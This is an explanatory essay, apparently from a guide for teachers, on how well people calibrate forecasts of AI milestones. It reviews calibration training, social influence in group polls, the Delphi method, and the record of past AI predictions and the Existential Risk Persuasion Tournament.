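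A perfectly calibrated student who gives ten 90% intervals will miss one on average, but the number of misses varies a lot by chance. The chance of exactly k misses is C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from ten. The table compares this student with one whose "90%" intervals contain the answer only half the time.

| Misses out of ten | Well-calibrated student | Student who is right half the time |
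|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 39% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% |
| 4 or more | 1% | 83% |

If 30 perfectly calibrated students each gave 90% intervals for ten questions, about two of them would miss three or more. Four misses are hard to explain by chance. Mild overconfidence is much harder to detect, because a student whose intervals contain the answer 80% of the time has only a 12% chance of missing four or more. On fifty questions, this student would miss ten on average and a perfectly calibrated student would miss five, so it is easier to tell them apart.

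Pooling the class's answers to the same ten questions helps less than it seems to, because nearly everyone will get a question with a surprising answer wrong. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, warn about deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia, and recommend using many questions. The organiser should also check how wide the intervals are, because a student who knows nothing can get a perfect nine out of ten by giving nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one.

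### Alpert and Raiffa's students

The classic interval experiment is in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft from 1969. They asked Harvard Business School students, who all knew the basics of decision analysis, for several points on their probability distribution for each unknown quantity. Different groups received different instructions for the lowest and highest points.

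| Lowest and highest points requested | Answers that should fall outside | Answers that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 0.2% | 40% |
| "Minimum" and "maximum" possible | none | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high | no exact figure | 38% |

The students missed surprisingly often, and just as surprisingly, their results barely changed when they were asked for limits that the truth should fall outside one-tenth as often. They seem to have given a plausible low and high figure whatever probability they were asked for. If respondents to AI surveys do the same, their "10% year" may be close to the year they would have given for 1%.

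The middle intervals, which should have contained half the answers, were also too narrow. "Twice as many fell outside as inside", according to a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). Alpert and Raiffa did not think telling everyone to widen their intervals would be enough, because the error varied so much between people and between questions.

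More information doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. In a 1973 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 31 people forecast quantities such as the US consumer price index, with years of past figures in front of them, but 42% of the outcomes fell outside their 98% intervals. If they had used the lowest and highest past values as their intervals, they would have had no misses on 11 of the 14 questions. Giving a class a chart of AI benchmark scores may therefore make its forecasts more confident without making them better.

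### Training with feedback

Alpert and Raiffa also tried to train people. About 230 students gave intervals for ten quantities, received a detailed report on their results and an appeal to spread out their extreme values, and then did ten more. Misses on the 98% intervals fell from 39% to 23% in the business school groups and from 21% to 9% in a class of students from other departments. Even after training, the students missed several times more often than the 2% expected. More practice helped in another experiment, in which 22 students estimated 18 proportions in each of four sessions, with feedback after each. Their misses fell from 39% to 12%.

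Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave participants much more training, with 11 sessions of 200 questions and full feedback after each. Participants learned a lot, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

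The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for organisations, likens calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit and repetition. The comparison doesn't fit people who improved in one session and then stopped improving. The lesson they learned so quickly was probably a simple one, such as "I should be less sure."

A follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), supports this reading. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates to 12 untrained people, 15 people they had trained three to twelve months earlier, and eight researchers, including themselves, who knew the literature on overconfidence.

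| Group | Average confidence | Correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74% | 68% | +6 points |
| Trained | 65% | 68% | −3 points |
| Researchers | 68% | 75% | −7 points |

(The study gives the trained group's share of correct answers as both 67% and 68%, but only 68% fits the reported difference.) The researchers had overcorrected, so every one of them was underconfident, and as a group they were no better calibrated than the untrained people. The trained group did best, but perhaps only because the test happened to be about as hard as the ones they had trained on. All three groups were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident, or least underconfident, on hard ones. Ideally, average confidence would fall as much as the share of correct answers when questions get harder. In the trained group it fell only 30% as much, no better than the 37% in the untrained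 group.

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found the same problem in a modern commercial course. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts answered 20 true/false questions and 20 interval questions about city populations, completed three or four hours of online training, and then took a matched test. Their intervals improved by about one standard deviation, a large effect. But they were already underconfident on the true/false questions, and the course made them more so. Improvement on one task did not predict improvement on the other.

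Averaged over both tasks, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1. The final average was close to zero because two opposite errors cancelled out, with intervals still too narrow and true/false answers now too cautious. Because an average can hide such errors, a teacher should test students in more than one format before concluding that a lesson has worked. The study had no untrained comparison group, and most analysts took the second test within days, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

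### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that training improves real forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. In the first year, the team randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to probability training, training in thinking through scenarios, or no training. Some worked alone, some alone but able to see how others' forecasts were spread, and some in online teams.

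Training took about 45 minutes. The probability course taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and other common errors. Over two years, participants forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could update their forecasts at any time.

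In the first year, people working alone averaged a Brier score of 0.44 without training and 0.40 with probability training on forecasts from the first week of a question. This version of the score is doubled, so always forecasting 50% gets 0.5. Teams did better still, and those with probability training scored 0.35.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training experiments for four years and found that trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones each year, or about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations across forecasters. The gain is modest, but impressive for less than an hour of training. Practice alone did much less. People who came back for another year without training were no more accurate than untrained newcomers.

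The training mixed many kinds of advice, and the experiments can't separate their effects. In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported which principles they had used. Those who had compared the question with similar past cases were more accurate, while the political principles, such as studying the main power players, made no clear difference. But forecasters chose which principles to use, and they may have used past cases mainly on questions that had good statistics. Comparing with past cases is also the hardest advice to apply to AI, because there are no past cases of machines taking over all human tasks.

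Calibration improved along with accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly half a million forecasts from 2,860 people over three years. Overall, the forecasters were overconfident by only 3 percentage points. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 1 point. These forecasters were far better calibrated than Alpert and Raiffa's students, but their task was easier because they stated probabilities instead of naming limits and could revise their forecasts as news came in. They were also unusually keen. Everyone had to hold a degree and complete about two hours of tests before starting.

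### Carlini's quiz

Late in 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Readers answered many of them with a 90% interval. One question was what share of contestants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

Carlini (2025) found that no possible answer fell inside more than half of the intervals for 2027, so at least half of the readers must be wrong, even though anyone could have guaranteed being right by entering 0% to 100%. Some put their upper limit below 50%, although Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 model could probably already beat half the contestants. On another question, a few readers were 90% sure the most valuable AI laboratories would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, while one person entered $2 billion to $20 trillion.

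One question is weak evidence about calibration, but Carlini saw overconfidence throughout the quiz, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad. Many readers' intervals for US unemployment excluded 4%, roughly the rate at the time. Carelessness may explain some of this, since Carlini expected the quiz to take about half an hour, or about a minute per question.

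A teacher can use the same check without waiting for HLMI. Suppose 30 students each give an 80% interval for its arrival, and the teacher counts how many intervals contain each year. If the most popular year appears in only 15 of them, at least half of the class will miss, compared with the 20% expected from well-calibrated forecasters over many questions. Passing the check doesn't show that the intervals are right, since all 30 could contain 2040 and still miss the actual arrival year.

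### What experts do better than students

Experts' greater knowledge helps them. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that political knowledge, cognitive ability and open-mindedness were among the traits that predicted accuracy in the IARPA tournament. In the 500-question test, the researchers adjusted their confidence to each question's difficulty about twice as well as the other groups, though only 60% as much as they should have.

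Knowing a subject does not reliably make people better at judging how much they don't know about it. Moore and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study, in which political experts were persistently overconfident and no more accurate than people forecasting outside their own field. Kelly and Mandel found that when analysts estimated city populations, their intervals were slightly less likely to contain the true figure for cities they knew well, perhaps because they gave narrower intervals for familiar places.

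Weather forecasters are the usual counterexample. In two small experiments, forecasters gave 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature and missed 27% and 21% of the time, close to the expected 25%. They forecast the same thing every day and learn the answer the next. But regular practice and prompt feedback may not be enough for good calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe another group of weather forecasters who were badly calibrated, and a film expert who predicted cinema attendance for more than a year, saw every result, and improved only in the first few days.

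AI researchers asked about HLMI know the field but lack feedback on forecasts of this kind. A student can therefore be as well calibrated as a professor by giving wider intervals. The professor's greater knowledge should produce narrower intervals that still contain the outcome often enough, but this can be checked only once outcomes are known.

### From trivia to milestones decades away

A student who has practised on trivia until their 90% intervals contain 90% of the answers has probably learned how much to widen their intervals for trivia of that difficulty. They would need to widen them more for a harder subject. In a simulated factory, people's 98% intervals missed the outcome 7% of the time for events one day ahead, 24% for two days and 32% for three. These results can't be extrapolated to 2050, but they give no reason to expect that people who are calibrated on short-term questions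 will stay calibrated on forecasts decades ahead.

People who forecast distant milestones also don't get the feedback that makes good calibration reasonable to expect. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, proved that forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will advance quickly and 20 milestones will all arrive by 2040, and a 50% chance that none will. The student correctly gives each milestone 50%, but will look badly calibrated in 2040 whether all 20 have arrived or none have.

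Short AI questions avoid some of these problems because they at least concern the right subject. They are also worth adding because forecasters who were skilled in other areas were still surprised by AI. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recalls commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores. The actual scores fell in the far upper tail of those forecasts.

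But accuracy on one-year questions is weak evidence of accuracy over the long run. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts in its 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care. The same forecasters gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI. Their results are a reason to trust their benchmark forecasts, but the 2030 date also depends on how benchmark scores relate to doing every human task, which the one-year questions did not test.

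Steinhardt has taught a forecasting course at Berkeley that combines these kinds of practice. According to a summary of *Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course lecture notes*, students make real forecasts every week, do calibration exercises, discuss their reasoning and compete on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard can show who forecast best, but measuring how much students learned from the course would require a comparison group.

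Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice came closer to such a test in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. Over 11 weeks, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football. The researchers compared similar students and found that under 30 minutes of a harder version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. They call the study exploratory, and football forecasts can be checked sooner and more often than forecasts of AI timelines.

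### Techniques that narrow the gap

Changing the question can help as much as training. Laboratory work on question forms found that asking separately for a low and a high figure gives better intervals than asking for a range. Lichtenstein and colleagues report three other comparisons, all using limits that the true value should fall outside 2% of the time.

| Change to the question | Misses before | Misses after |
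|---|---|---|
| Ask for the middle points first and the extremes last | 16% | 8% |
| Ask for the 10% and 90% points too | 10% | 7% |
| Name the figures and ask for probabilities | 34% | 5% |

The last change is equivalent to replacing a fixed-probabilities question with a fixed-years question. The improvement is striking, but each group had only seven to nine students, and the figures the researchers chose may have hinted at roughly where the answer lay. An organiser who asks about 2035, 2050 and 2100 gives a similar hint without knowing the answer. Also, in one of the weather experiments, forecasters who named their own limits were better calibrated than the others.

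Haran's doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, presents a related method as a simple way to reduce excessive precision. People divide 100% probability among ranges that cover every possible value, and the researcher calculates the interval from their answers. For timelines, this method brings back the problem that the choice of ranges affects the answers.

Some evidence also supports thinking of reasons why an estimate could be wrong. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff describe early attempts as moderately successful, but Kelly and Mandel note that the similar technique of considering alternatives to one's best guess has done less well. They also warn that looking only for errors may lower the confidence of people who were already cautious enough. With timelines, it makes sense to consider both earlier and later dates. A student whose median is 2045 could imagine that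 HLMI arrived in 2030 and write down how it happened, then imagine that it still hasn't arrived in 2090 and explain why.

The analysts' course also taught an "equivalent bet". Suppose a student gives 2032 to 2080 as a 90% interval for HLMI. They then choose between winning $1,000 if HLMI arrives in those years and spinning a wheel that gives them a 90% chance of winning $1,000. If they prefer the wheel, they are less than 90% confident in their interval and should widen it until they have no preference. The exercise makes "90%" concrete, but Kelly and Mandel tested only the course as a whole, so we don't know how much this part contributed.

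Some sensible ways of reducing overconfidence have failed. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) tried a procedure that played down numbers and made people compare how much they knew about different questions, but overconfidence hardly changed. In another experiment, researchers urged graduate students to check that their middle interval contained half of the probability. Most of the students who checked made it narrower.

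## Group polls in classrooms, at events and in expert panels

In classroom and conference polls, many people answer at once, often where they can see each other's answers. A private estimate is one a person records before learning what anyone else thinks. In a public poll, such as a show of hands or a live chart that grows as votes arrive, people see some of the other answers before giving their own.

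The difference matters because averaging a group's answers helps only when individual errors cancel out. If one student predicts HLMI twenty years too early and another twenty years too late, their average is right. If the second student copies the first, the average is twenty years too early, and the matching answers look like agreement.

### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this with 144 students at ETH Zurich. The students, in groups of 12, answered six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the country registered in 2006, and gave five estimates in a row for each. They sat in separate cubicles and could not talk. They saw no one else's answers for two of the questions, the group's average from the previous round for another two, and every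 individual estimate for the other two. The researchers paid for accuracy and gave nothing extra for agreeing with the group or beating it, so students had no financial reason to follow the others unless they thought the others knew something.

When students saw other answers, the spread of the estimates shrank sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly. An identity that holds for any set of estimates shows how this can happen:

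average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group average + spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance from the group average. Suppose three students date a milestone at 2035, 2045 and 2070, then see the class average and each move halfway towards it. The milestone arrives in 2040.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 2035, 2045, 2070 | 2042.5, 2047.5, 2060 |
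| Class average | 2050 | 2050 |
| Squared error of the class average | 100 | 100 |
| Spread | 217 | 54 |
| Average squared error of individuals | 317 | 154 |

Individual students' dates are closer to the truth on average, but the class average is exactly as wrong as before. The range has also become misleading, because the original dates fell on both sides of 2040 and the new ones are all too late.

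Much the same happened in Zurich. Lorenz and colleagues ranked each group's 12 estimates and counted how many of the middle ones were needed to enclose the true value. Groups that saw other answers needed about one more estimate at each end. Students in these groups also gained confidence relative to students who saw no other answers.

In the rounds with feedback, even the first estimates seemed less spread out, although nobody had seen any answers yet. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students avoided extreme answers because they knew others would see them. A teacher can reduce this problem by collecting the estimates before mentioning that the class will see them. A few students also typed absurdly large numbers to see how far they could move the average, which is another reason to display the median instead.

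The group's error fell slightly when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues think this was luck, due to the questions they chose. Most students guessed too low, but a few guessed so high that the average was far above the truth, so moving towards it brought the typical guess closer to the truth. Timeline forecasts also include a few very late dates, so showing the average would usually pull a class towards later years, whether or not later years are right.

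### When other people's answers help

The damage can be greater when people answer one after another. In an experiment described in National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds*, a researcher asked 82 visitors at a university open day to guess the number of sweets in a jar. The jar held 752, and their median guess was 751. Other groups first heard the previous guess, a random earlier guess or the average of all earlier guesses, and their medians ranged from 882 to 1,109. Students who take turns naming a year aloud in class also hear earlier guesses before giving their own.

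But some experiments have found benefits. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions on a scale from 0 to 100. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they saw the others' answers, and to 9.8 a round later. Individual errors can fall without any improvement in the group average, as in the example of the three students, but they still matter if each person will act on their own estimate.

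*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. It found that whether influence improves a group's estimates depends on how concentrated that influence is in a few people, in combination with how the first estimates are distributed. In the mathematical model in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (Tian, Wang and Bullo, 2022), influence helps when the more accurate people carry more weight.

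The teacher or the most confident student is likely to have the most influence on a class discussion of AI timelines. Calibration tests show that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so a teacher can't assume that discussion will make the class's forecasts more accurate.

### One instructor's account of students' views

An instructor at an American public university, who writes on LessWrong as dvd, described what students there thought about AI in the spring and summer of 2026. Every student in dvd's global politics courses submitted written answers before class, and those who wanted to speak then joined a discussion. These students had done readings and heard lectures on AI and its risks, and had nearly finished a project with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. dvd also drew on a day-long AI workshop that students chose to attend.

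These students did not feel that AI had progressed quickly. They had used chatbots since shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 could already do most of what they wanted, apart from making images and video. They expected AI to keep changing about as slowly as the iPhone. Yet when dvd asked whether AI could do a particular thing by a particular year, they typically gave fairly early dates. They denied that this was fast, or that it would have surprised a visitor from 2019.

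The two answers contradict each other less than they seem to, because "fast" has no fixed meaning and most of these students were judging from about three years of their own experience. dvd suggests that they may have given chatbots harder work at 19 than at 16 without noticing that their standards had risen. Poll questions should therefore name a task and a year, since a teacher who had asked only whether AI was progressing quickly would have concluded that this class had long timelines.

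The written submissions are the strongest part of the method. Some students independently suggested in writing that AI companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms, before anyone raised the idea in discussion. They therefore did not get it from one persuasive speaker, though they may have picked it up from the same readings or social media.

But dvd calls the account a "synthetic consensus" and gives almost no numbers. The account doesn't show how many students held each view, what dates they gave, or whether anyone changed their mind between writing and speaking. Students who stayed out of the discussion may have disagreed with those who spoke. Another instructor, who had taught students about AI at a state school, commented that they had not particularly noticed students denying rapid progress, or the opposite.

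The instructor can also influence students' answers, as dvd acknowledges. dvd argued hard that progress had been rapid and had students try GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The students accepted one of the arguments only because "the guy who grades the exam says so". Students' agreement with their teacher is therefore weak evidence of what they believe. Their denial of rapid progress is more credible, because they maintained it against the person who marks their work.

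The shows of hands are harder to interpret. dvd reports "a lot of hands" for the statement "I believe I will personally starve to death" because of economic changes caused by AI, but also describes this generation as prone to "hyperbolic despair", so some students may have been expressing a mood rather than a forecast. Students can also look around before deciding, and an unraised hand may mean disagreement, doubt or inattention. Asking everyone to write down a probability would avoid most of these problems and take only a minute longer.

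### Polling an audience at Harvard

A poll with exact numbers can still be hard to interpret. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled an audience at Harvard about the risk of human extinction. Anyone who polls an audience about dates instead will face the same problems of method.

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. People answered an anonymous online poll before and after the event. They gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, by choosing one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%,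 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%.

Before the talk, the audience's median answer was already in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in the 2023 ESPAI. Kestin and Soares had told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the answers. The researchers had answered more than two years earlier and typed in their own figures, while the audience chose from a menu whose middle option was labelled "roughly a coin flip". As with ranges of years, a middle option may attract people who have no firm view.

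Much of the gap probably arose because people worried about AI were more interested in attending. Another question in the poll helps to test this, because earlier surveys had used the same wording. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of this audience agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of American voters in 2023. Neither the answer ranges nor the assumption about AI companies can explain that difference. Opinion may have changed since those surveys, but a poll at such an event can't replace a poll of the university, let alone the public. Only four of the people in the main analysis were undergraduates.

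Many people also answered only once. Of about 180 attendees, 129 took the first poll and 113 the second, but Kestin and Soares could match only 89 people across both. Among these 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. If the 40 people who took only the first poll had not changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 would have been about 4 points instead of 6. A teacher can lose fewer responses by having students write both answers on the same sheet and hand it in at the end.

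The median appears to have risen much more, from 50% to 70%, but those figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Wide ranges hide some changes and exaggerate others. Someone who moved from 41% to 59% would show no change, while someone who moved from 59% to 61% would seem to have moved 20 points.

The rise is hard to attribute to the arguments alone. People who had just heard a speaker warn of extinction may have felt pressure to report more concern, though anonymity should have reduced it. The effect also varied with how much people said they already knew. Of the 15 who had previously heard "a little", nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. But the poll asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just heard many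 new arguments might have rated that knowledge lower than they would have beforehand. Asking about background in the first poll would avoid this problem.

### How the Delphi method works

The Delphi method is meant to let people learn from each other without the pressure of a meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it in the 1950s. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. After several rounds, the organiser takes the average or median of the final answers as the group's forecast.

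*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) made the method famous. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 experts. Of these, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and about half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The experts formed six panels, on subjects including scientific breakthroughs, automation and space, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart.

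The panel on scientific breakthroughs first listed 49 inventions that the world needed and could achieve within 50 years. In the second round, panellists divided their probability for each invention among a series of time periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person gave it a 50% chance of being achieved. In the third, the panel learned where it broadly agreed, and people whose dates were unusually early or late gave their reasons. In the fourth, panellists saw the majority's view beside the minority's reasons and gave their dates again.

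Across the panels, the range of years covering the middle half of answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its initial width by the end. This figure includes only questions that the organisers asked more than once, and they had dropped some questions on which the panels disagreed widely. They also reworded many questions between rounds. For the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities, the median forecast moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 as the wording became clearer. Gordon and Helmer could not tell how much of the narrowing came from persuasion and how much from panellists coming to interpret the questions the same way.

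The automation panel was asked when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the third round, the median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. Gordon and Helmer then explained that "comprehend" meant only being able to respond to printed questions. In the final round, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000. No machine could do this in 2000, so the panel's answers had become less accurate as they converged.

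Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that panel membership kept changing, that many questions were ambiguous, and that they had not pressed hard enough for the reasons behind minority opinions. They also accepted that feedback exerts a "milder form of anonymous social pressure", so anonymity reduces conformity but does not remove it.

### Tests of its accuracy

RAND then tested the method on questions with known answers. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) asked students, mostly from UCLA, to estimate figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students estimated again after seeing their group's median and the range containing the middle half of its answers. The median became more accurate on 89 of 220 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80.

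Dalkey found that part of the explanation was that students who kept their first estimates had tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. When the less accurate students moved towards the middle, they usually pulled the group's average closer to the truth. This fits the condition in Tian and colleagues' model, but the improvement depends on some people having useful knowledge and trusting it. Students who refuse to change their date for HLMI may not know more about it than those who do.

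The spread of answers shrank faster than the group's error, so for any given spread, the error was larger in the second round than in the first. Close agreement after feedback is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the same agreement among private estimates.

Delphi also did better than open discussion in most of the early comparisons. When Dalkey had two groups of five answer 20 questions, anonymous questionnaires gave the better answer 13 times and face-to-face discussion seven times, a difference that could easily be chance. In a study by Campbell that Dalkey describes, groups forecast 16 economic indicators. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups free to use any method were more accurate on two.

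Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the later research in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. Delphi beat a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary group meetings in five studies and lost in one. These counts don't measure the size of the differences, and most of the experiments used students and simplified versions of Delphi.

A tougher test compares Delphi with people who answer several times without seeing anyone else's answers. Rowe and Wright report that in such studies feedback added nothing or even made the results worse. Some of Delphi's apparent advantage may therefore come from people reconsidering their answers. In most of these experiments, however, people saw only averages. In their own 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that accuracy improved most when people saw others' reasons without any averages. These people changed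 their answers less often, but the changes they made tended to be improvements. Dalkey had found no benefit from adding reasons to the statistics, so the evidence is mixed.

Expertise may matter too. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 study in which panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field, but less accurate on questions outside it. Classes that know little about AI may likewise become less accurate over repeated rounds. As with calibration tests, though, results on questions that researchers could soon check may not carry over to milestones decades away.

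### Recent Delphi studies of AI

Researchers now use Delphi for AI mainly to judge risks and policies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts rated 24 risks, explained their ratings, saw others' responses and could then revise their own. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual.

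Polling experts over several rounds can't fix a loosely worded question, as the definition of "catastrophe" shows. It included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less extreme. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. Members of a timeline panel who understood "AGI" differently could likewise converge on a date without agreeing on what they were forecasting. Written reasons can reveal such misunderstandings, as when several of the experts said they had struggled to apply the harm scale to the welfare of AI systems.

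A Policy Delphi uses similar rounds to bring out disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes one held in mid-2024 with 29 European experts. The first round was meant to find the issues they disagreed on most. Some experts dropped out between the two rounds, and the number of academics specialising in AI governance, law and ethics fell from eight to six. If people with unusual views are more likely to leave, a panel can seem to converge even though nobody has changed their mind. The organiser should therefore compare the rounds using only people who answered both.

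Some researchers are replacing human panellists with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) does this for risk estimates, and cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Simulated panels cost little to run, and nobody drops out. But if one model simulates every expert, the simulated experts are likely to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may be little more informative than one.

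### A version for one lesson

A class can run a short Delphi exercise with paper slips. Each student privately writes the probability that a clearly defined milestone will arrive by, say, 2030, 2035 and 2050, with a sentence of explanation. The teacher collects the slips and reads out some of the reasons for high and low answers, without naming students or saying which reasons are more convincing. Students then write a second set of probabilities, and the teacher reveals the class medians only after collecting the second slips.

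The teacher should keep and report both sets of answers, since they show what students thought before and after hearing each other's reasons. To test whether the reasons made any difference, the teacher could ask a random half of the class to spend the same few minutes reconsidering their answers alone. If both halves change their answers by similar amounts, the extra time to think probably explains most of the change.

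## Forecasts compared with what happened

Predictions of human-level AI have a long and mostly poor record. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 dated predictions made since 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and predictions whose dates had already passed. According to Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University responded to the 2023 ESPAI by citing a 2012 finding that experts' long-term predictions about AI had been no more accurate than the public's.

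A study like this can identify only the predictions that named too early a date. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so forecasts of earlier dates were wrong, but nobody could yet tell whether a forecast of 2150 was too late. Testing whether forecasters lean early or late requires milestones that have already arrived, and most of the recent ones came sooner than forecasters expected.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

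The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats to humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the two sides debated before forecasting again. Participants could win prizes for good written explanations.

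The debate did little to bring the two sides together on AI. Hadshar gives a final median of 2060 for "advanced AI" among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts. Over the tournament, the spread of dates fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among the experts. On whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the spread fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among AI experts. Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so one or two people could account for the increases in the experts' spread. Some participants argued for early dates because recent progress had been impressive, and others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past.

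By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
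| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

These forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide removed from the air by machines, the medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on these questions, as they had on AI, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

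Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both did far better than a group of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

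Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks by 2100, so it didn't show whose long-run views to trust, which the organisers had also hoped to learn. More questions come due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. AI experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, their Brier penalties will be 0.83 and 0.98. If he hasn't, both will be below 0.01, so the two groups' scores will differ by much only if AGI arrives early.

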